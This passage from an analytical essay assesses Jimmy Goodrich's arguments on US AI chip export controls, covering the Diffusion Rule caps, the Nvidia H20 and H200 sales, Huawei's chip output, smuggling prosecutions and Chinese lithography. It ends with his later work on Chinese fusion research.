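To show how generous the cap was, Goodrich said the fastest supercomputer in the United States, which models nuclear weapons at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 44,000 GPUs. He said any tier-two country could build a machine of that size.

His figure of 44,000 is the number of processors in one machine, whereas the cap limits the total computing power that all licensed buyers in a country can acquire over three years. The two can be compared only if each Livermore processor scores about the same as an H100 on BIS's measure, and he didn't say whether it does. If it does, a copy of the machine would use 88% of the country's allowance and leave about 6,000 H100 equivalents for all other licensed buyers until the end of 2027. A weapons laboratory's computer is also an odd benchmark for AI. Heim mentioned that Elon Musk had just announced a cluster of 100,000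 H100s, twice the cap.

Even so, Goodrich's conclusion was stronger than his example. Validated companies had separate allowances, so a tier-two country could have ended up with several machines larger than Livermore's.

### Could China fill the gap?

The companies' main objection was that buyers whom Washington turned away would buy from China instead. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, Glueck (2024) gave Oracle's view that the rule would guarantee China most of the world's advanced AI business. Breaking Defense (2025) cites drones as a precedent, since Chinese models arguably spread around the world after the United States restricted its own exports. Nvidia said the rule threatened "to derail innovation and economic growth worldwide", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*. SIA, which Goodrich had recently left, complained to Biden in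 a joint letter with the equipment makers' association, according to Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Blasts Biden AI Move, Lauds Trump Actions* (2025).

Goodrich thought businesses always resist new regulation, citing seat belts and the American law against bribing foreign officials. But an industry that always complains may still be right about a particular rule. Goodrich advised listeners to watch what companies told their shareholders, because some had predicted catastrophe in public before and then reported no effect. This is a sensible test, but it could show little two days after the rule came out, because exporters had until 15 May to comply. In 2022 he had himself passed on companies' forecasts of lost revenue.

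His stronger reply was that China would struggle to supply AI accelerators, although he admitted that Huawei phones, cloud services and surveillance systems were all over the developing world. China had one or perhaps two factories making advanced chips at around 7 nanometres, which he put two or three generations behind the leaders. SMIC reportedly had low yields, meaning that too many of the chips on each wafer were defective, and Chinese suppliers were struggling to fill orders even from Baidu and Tencent. Chinese efforts to make high-bandwidth memory were only starting and were years behind. He expected China to reach 5 nanometres and maybe 4, but to compete abroad it would need millions of chips, with enough memory and packaging for them.

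Software was a further obstacle. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and a customer who bought Huawei's chips would have to move everything to Huawei's MindSpore. Goodrich doubted that a company in Thailand had people who could do that. He expected buyers who wanted to avoid the licensing to choose Nvidia's H20 instead, which anyone outside the embargoed countries could buy without a licence and which was good enough for inference. (Heim pointed out that China could buy it too.)

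Goodrich said nobody had found a data centre outside China running on Chinese-made chips equivalent to at least 10,000 to 20,000 H100s. Heim had looked through a database of about 700 AI systems. Of the 260 or so whose hardware was known, only two had been trained on Huawei's Ascend 910 chips.

The points about production seem to me much stronger than this last one. Until January 2025 most countries could buy Nvidia's chips freely and had little reason to try Huawei's, so we can't infer from the absence of Chinese-equipped data centres what those countries would do once Nvidia's chips were rationed. Heim's database also covers how models were trained, while Goodrich expected many sovereign projects to do inference. The shortage of Chinese chips matters whatever customers prefer, because if SMIC can't make enough for Baidu, it can't supply Brazil either.

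Goodrich described how Beijing could get around even the shortage. It could tell Chinese companies to use more H20s at home, then export the Huawei chips this freed to a few prominent projects and announce that the American rule had failed. He advised looking at total numbers instead of showpieces. But every H20 Nvidia sold in China still made the rule a little easier to undermine, and Heim thought the controls should eventually cover that chip as well.

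Heim said the most likely way for the policy to fail was for officials to assume that China's weakness would last. Goodrich agreed that this could change, and said Washington should closely review the rule if China became able to make millions of comparable chips with comparable memory. China's ability to do that would depend mostly on its chipmaking equipment. Limits on Nvidia's sales to Malaysia or the UAE don't restrict China's access to that equipment, and SMIC had already reached 7 nanometres with imported machines. Goodrich said "all roads lead back" to the controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced chip production for this reason. He thought the rest of the policy would collapse "like a house of cards" if those controls failed.

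## Later interviews, and how his claims have held up, 2025 to 2026

The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, about when compliance was due to start, so companies never had to comply with it. The administration instead issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend AI chips. The Commerce Department argued that American export controls cover the chips because Huawei probably used American technology to make them, according to Associated Press' *China Blasts New U.S. Rule Banning Use of Huawei's Ascend* (2025). A company in Thailand that installed them might therefore be breaking American law. China replied that the guidance could undermine the truce in the trade war, Lim (2025) reported in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips*.

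There is little public record of what Goodrich has said about chips since then. The two most useful interviews are from summer 2025, and both concern Nvidia's H20. In January he had mentioned the H20 mainly as a chip that foreign buyers could order without a licence.

### The H20

The US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed itself that summer, after Nvidia lobbied for months and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. The government would take 15% of the proceeds, a deal that Heim and Miller discussed in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* on the H20. Goodrich told the Financial Times that the chip was "the gasoline fueling China's AI engine", according to The Decoder's *Former officials say Nvidia's H20 chip will aid China's military AI*. Twenty former officials and experts made a similar case in a letter to the Commerce Department. Nvidia called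 the criticism "misguided" and denied that the H20 would improve anyone's military capabilities.

Goodrich's reason was the chip's memory. A language model produces text one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, so fast memory can matter more than fast calculation. The 2023 controls limited calculation, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below that limit but gave it memory that no Chinese chip could match. The letter's signatories said it outperformed even the H100 at inference.

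On 15 August he made a longer case on TBPN, a technology talk show. TBPN Digest's summary of the interview, *Export control expert Jimmy Goodrich* (2025), reports that he called the H20 the world's best inference chip by cost per token. He said Nvidia could supply millions of them, and that Chinese developers had been learning its CUDA software since college. But he said he worried more about AI agents and drones than about economic competition. Agents running in dozens of data centres could search for software vulnerabilities and attack them faster than before. Networks of drones could collect battlefield communications, transcribe them and send commanders an analysis in real time.

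The danger of an attacker running huge numbers of AI agents is the better reason to stop the sales, because that would take huge numbers of chips, so limits on quantity would matter. An army that wants to transcribe intercepted radio traffic could probably manage with a few thousand chips, which it could get from Huawei or smugglers.

He also complained that plans for American controls leak months in advance, which lets Beijing stockpile while Washington argues in public and then adopts half of the plan. Advance warning explains the stockpiling better than the weak enforcement he had blamed when he spoke to Economy.

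Goodrich said Beijing was under conflicting pressures, because DeepSeek, Baidu and Tencent wanted the best chips from anywhere, while Xi Jinping wanted self-sufficiency and a dozen Chinese suppliers wanted the market. The next chip offered to China, Nvidia's H200, tested this account. It has more than six times the H20's processing power, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to China, a few hours after a federal prosecutor in Texas announced that $160 million worth of H100s and H200s had been intercepted, as Schneider recounted in another ChinaTalk *EMERGENCY POD*. Formal approval came on 14 January 2026, with a 25% tariff, according to BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*.

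At the end of April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, connects this with a speech in which Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said Chinese AI "must take the path of independent innovation". Tencent had signalled that it would buy the chips, and the state-run *Global Times* blamed Nvidia for demanding payment upfront with no refunds. The split Goodrich had described was real, but by the spring of 2026 the state seemed to be winning.

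### Huawei's output

In January 2025 Goodrich argued that China could not export AI chips at scale because it could not make enough for itself. The first official estimate supported him. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS under Trump, told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, as Zafar reported in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Even if every chip equalled an H100, which is a generous assumption, and Huawei exported them all, they would fill the Diffusion Rule's basic three-year caps for only four of the roughly 120 tier-two countries and leave none for China.

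Kessler was defending the controls and had a reason to prefer a low number. But an outside analysis, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), also found a firm limit on production, set by the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Huawei had a stock of processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, that TSMC had made for it. It still needed high-bandwidth memory, and China made almost none. Some of Huawei's output therefore depended on past imports that it could not easily repeat.

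ITIF's *Backfire* (2025) argues that the controls strengthened Huawei. It cites reports that Huawei can already replace the H20, and the company's claim that it had replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards by 2023. Huawei's own operating system, launched in 2019 because of the restrictions, has nearly a billion users. This is good evidence that Huawei survived and adapted, but not much evidence about exports of AI chips, because a chip can match the H20 in tests and still be unavailable in the quantities a foreign data centre needs.

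Evidence about foreign customers is thinner than about production. The broadest recent assessment, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), compares China with the G7 and its partners in eight parts of the AI industry. It rates the G7 group as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, and China as dominant in connected devices. That fits what Goodrich had conceded about Huawei's phones and surveillance systems, though he had been less dismissive of its cloud services.

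The May 2025 guidance makes the lack of large foreign orders for Huawei chips hard to interpret. A Malaysian company that stays with Nvidia may have found no Huawei chips for sale, or it may fear American penalties. For the same reason, nobody can now cleanly test whether rationing Nvidia's chips would have sent customers to Huawei.

China has done better in AI models than in chips. Goodrich placed it just behind the United States in December 2024, and Goujon and colleagues rated the two sides as equal in August 2026.

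### Smuggling

Goodrich's claim that diversion needed closer oversight has the strongest support. In January 2025 his evidence was little more than sales figures from Southeast Asia and a story about a fake data centre. Prosecutors have since described a similar deception. On 19 March 2026 US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, and two colleagues over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the accused sent servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia in 2024 and 2025, and used faked documents and dummy equipment to pass audits.

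Days later the authorities arrested three more people, who had allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million and signed false statements that the equipment was not going to China. CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* argues that enforcement should start at the factory because checks at the airport come too late.

Court cases reveal only the smugglers who were caught. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) has the most striking estimate of the total, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this would be about a million H100s. The actual number of chips depends on the mix, and the estimate comes from a firm that sells such data. But even if the true total is half that, Estevez's description of smuggling as a drip is no longer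 tenable.

The Diffusion Rule might have stopped part of this. If each of the 750 servers held the usual eight processors, the order came to 6,000 chips, more than three times what a small buyer could have taken without a licence. The smugglers would have had to split it among several companies or face an official review. The rule would probably have helped less in the Super Micro case, because Taiwan was in tier one, where shipments had no limit, and regular chip counts don't help much if inspectors are shown dummy equipment.

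Events in late 2026 suggest a different weakness. In November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a company at the centre of questions about diverted Nvidia chips. The Independent's *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had briefed Lutnick months earlier on a Megaspeed executive's suspected contacts with Chinese intelligence. On 3 December senators questioned Huang for three hours about diversion, and the Senate Banking Committee voted to subpoena Lutnick, who had by then agreed to testify on 17 December. Federal prosecutors have also subpoenaed Nvidia in criminal investigations of possible smuggling.

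Goodrich had argued that officials needed to know where the chips were. In the Megaspeed case, a senior official apparently had a warning and the department was slow to act on it, a problem that a register of chips would not fix. His older complaint about enforcement fits this case better than anything he said in defence of the Diffusion Rule. BIS has now issued another interim rule, and Congress has further bills pending, including the Remote Access Security Act, which is aimed at the rented computing power that the Diffusion Rule mostly did not restrict.

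### Chipmaking equipment

In January 2025 Goodrich said that the whole policy would collapse if the controls on chipmaking equipment failed. At about that time, engineers in Shenzhen were finishing a prototype EUV machine that nearly fills a factory floor, according to a Reuters report reproduced by SemiWiki. That April, ASML's chief executive still thought China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

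Goodrich may still be right. In December 2025, van Gerven considered even the word "prototype" generous for a machine that had produced only light (*China's EUV "breakthrough"?*, 2025). A production machine also has to focus the light with extremely accurate mirrors, align each layer with the last, and do this all day without breaking down. According to Trivium China's *US tells ASML it believes EUV tool has reached China* (2026), Lutnick told ASML in June 2026 that one of its EUV machines might have reached China, which ASML denied. If Lutnick was right, that was a failure of enforcement, not a Chinese engineering success.

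SMIC's progress with older machines matters more for now. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) argues that these machines are letting Chinese chipmakers expand "far faster than US policymakers had anticipated". It reports that SMIC is developing a 5-nanometre process that is much more expensive than TSMC's but could supply Huawei with large numbers of nearly up-to-date AI chips. Xie Zhifeng, one of SMIC's founders, goes further in ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance as Chinese Tech Sector Adapts* (2026), putting Chinese processors at the equivalent of 7 and 5 nanometres already. "Equivalent" is a loose term here, since he argues that the performance of the whole system matters more than the label.

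Chris McGuire, a former White House official who supports the controls, told Schneider in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei's chips have probably stalled at 7 nanometres. McGuire wants to show that the existing controls work. AEI wants stricter controls too, and its warning is more persuasive if China is advancing quickly. Both accounts can be true if SMIC has increased its output at 7 nanometres faster than it has moved to the next generation. Goodrich had expected China to reach 5 nanometres and perhaps 4, so the process itself would not have surprised him, though production on the scale AEI fears would have.

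Chinese deep ultraviolet machines are the more serious threat to his argument, because they could replace the imported machines that give Washington its leverage over SMIC. TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reports that SMIC has been testing a machine built for 28-nanometre chips by Yuliangsheng, a Chinese start-up. With multipatterning, such a machine could make more advanced chips. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reports that production is already under way.

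ChinaTechNews' *China's Path to Advanced Chipmaking Machines by 2030, According to Nvidia CEO* (2026) is more cautious. It finds no public evidence that Shanghai Micro Electronics, the best-known Chinese lithography firm, has a working immersion scanner, which passes light through water to print finer patterns. Huang still expects China to close the gap by 2030, but he wants to sell chips there, which gives him a strong reason to present the controls as futile. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi in February 2025 that the companies in Huawei's network were working towards more than 70% self-sufficiency across the chip industry by 2028.

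Washington is still tightening the equipment rules. FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commerce Department ordered American firms to stop selling equipment to several plants of Hua Hong, another big Chinese chipmaker. Washington's policy on memory is less consistent. CFR points out that the H200 contains HBM3e, a type of high-bandwidth memory that nobody may export to China separately. An approved H200 therefore gives China the component that Huawei lacks.

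Goodrich was probably right about the long run, since China cannot supply itself with chips without better machines. In the short run, finished chips seem to have mattered more. If the estimate of smuggled chips is roughly correct, China has obtained several times more computing power from them than Huawei could produce in all of 2025.

### From chips to fusion

While others argued about the H20, Goodrich was turning to China's investment in basic science. He had introduced the subject in the Hoover Institution conversation, where he said China was "almost at a breakout stage" of such investment. He described 20 new national laboratories and facilities, with projects ranging from experimental fusion reactors to deep-earth exploration. A senior figure in the Chinese science system had told him that China would not soon catch up in today's applied technologies but was much more confident about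 the next ones, such as quantum technology and high-energy physics.

Goodrich said young analysts all wanted to study semiconductors and AI, and he could count the people who tracked Chinese basic science on one or two hands. He knew of only one full-time programme on the subject, at Germany's Max Planck institute.

He began filling the gap himself. In February 2025 he spoke at the University of California San Diego about IGCC's *The Dawn of Big Science in China*, and the same year he lectured on China's laboratories and research programmes in the Osher Lifelong Learning Institute's *China's Big Science Bet*. His first paper on fusion, *Fusion and China's Quest for Energy Independence* (Goodrich, 2025), came out in May. In July he told the US energy secretary and the White House science adviser by email that Beijing had set up a $2.1 billion fusion company, copying in the heads of several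 national laboratories (*Beijing sets up $2.1 billion national fusion energy company*, Goodrich, 2025).

Part of his argument repeats what he had told Economy about solar cells and batteries. He told the New York Times in December 2025 that "the risk for the United States is we create a viable technical pathway first" and that China then builds it at scale sooner. The article, which Deccan Herald also ran as *Clean, limitless energy exists*, corrects his May paper's claim that the United States had no dedicated federal funding for fusion. The new Chinese company's capital was two and a half times the Energy Department's annual fusion budget, so that budget must be about $840 million.

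The other part concerns weapons. Lasers and powerful electrical pulses that compress fusion fuel also let scientists study nuclear explosions without a test, and China's weapons laboratory runs much of this research. Goodrich had touched on the problem in the Hoover conversation, where he called earlier American cooperation on supercomputing naive because some of it had directly helped simulate nuclear weapons. The problem became the main subject of *China May Grab a Lead in the Race for Military Fusion*, a *Wall Street Journal* article he wrote with David Feith of the Hudson Institute. In *China's Hidden Quest to Win in Pulsed Power Fusion* (2026), Goodrich put Chinese investment in new fusion projects at around $10 billion.

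He still does some work on chips. The programme for *Understanding China's Science & Technology Ambitions*, a two-day IGCC course he was to teach in June 2026, lists two case studies, on semiconductors and fusion.
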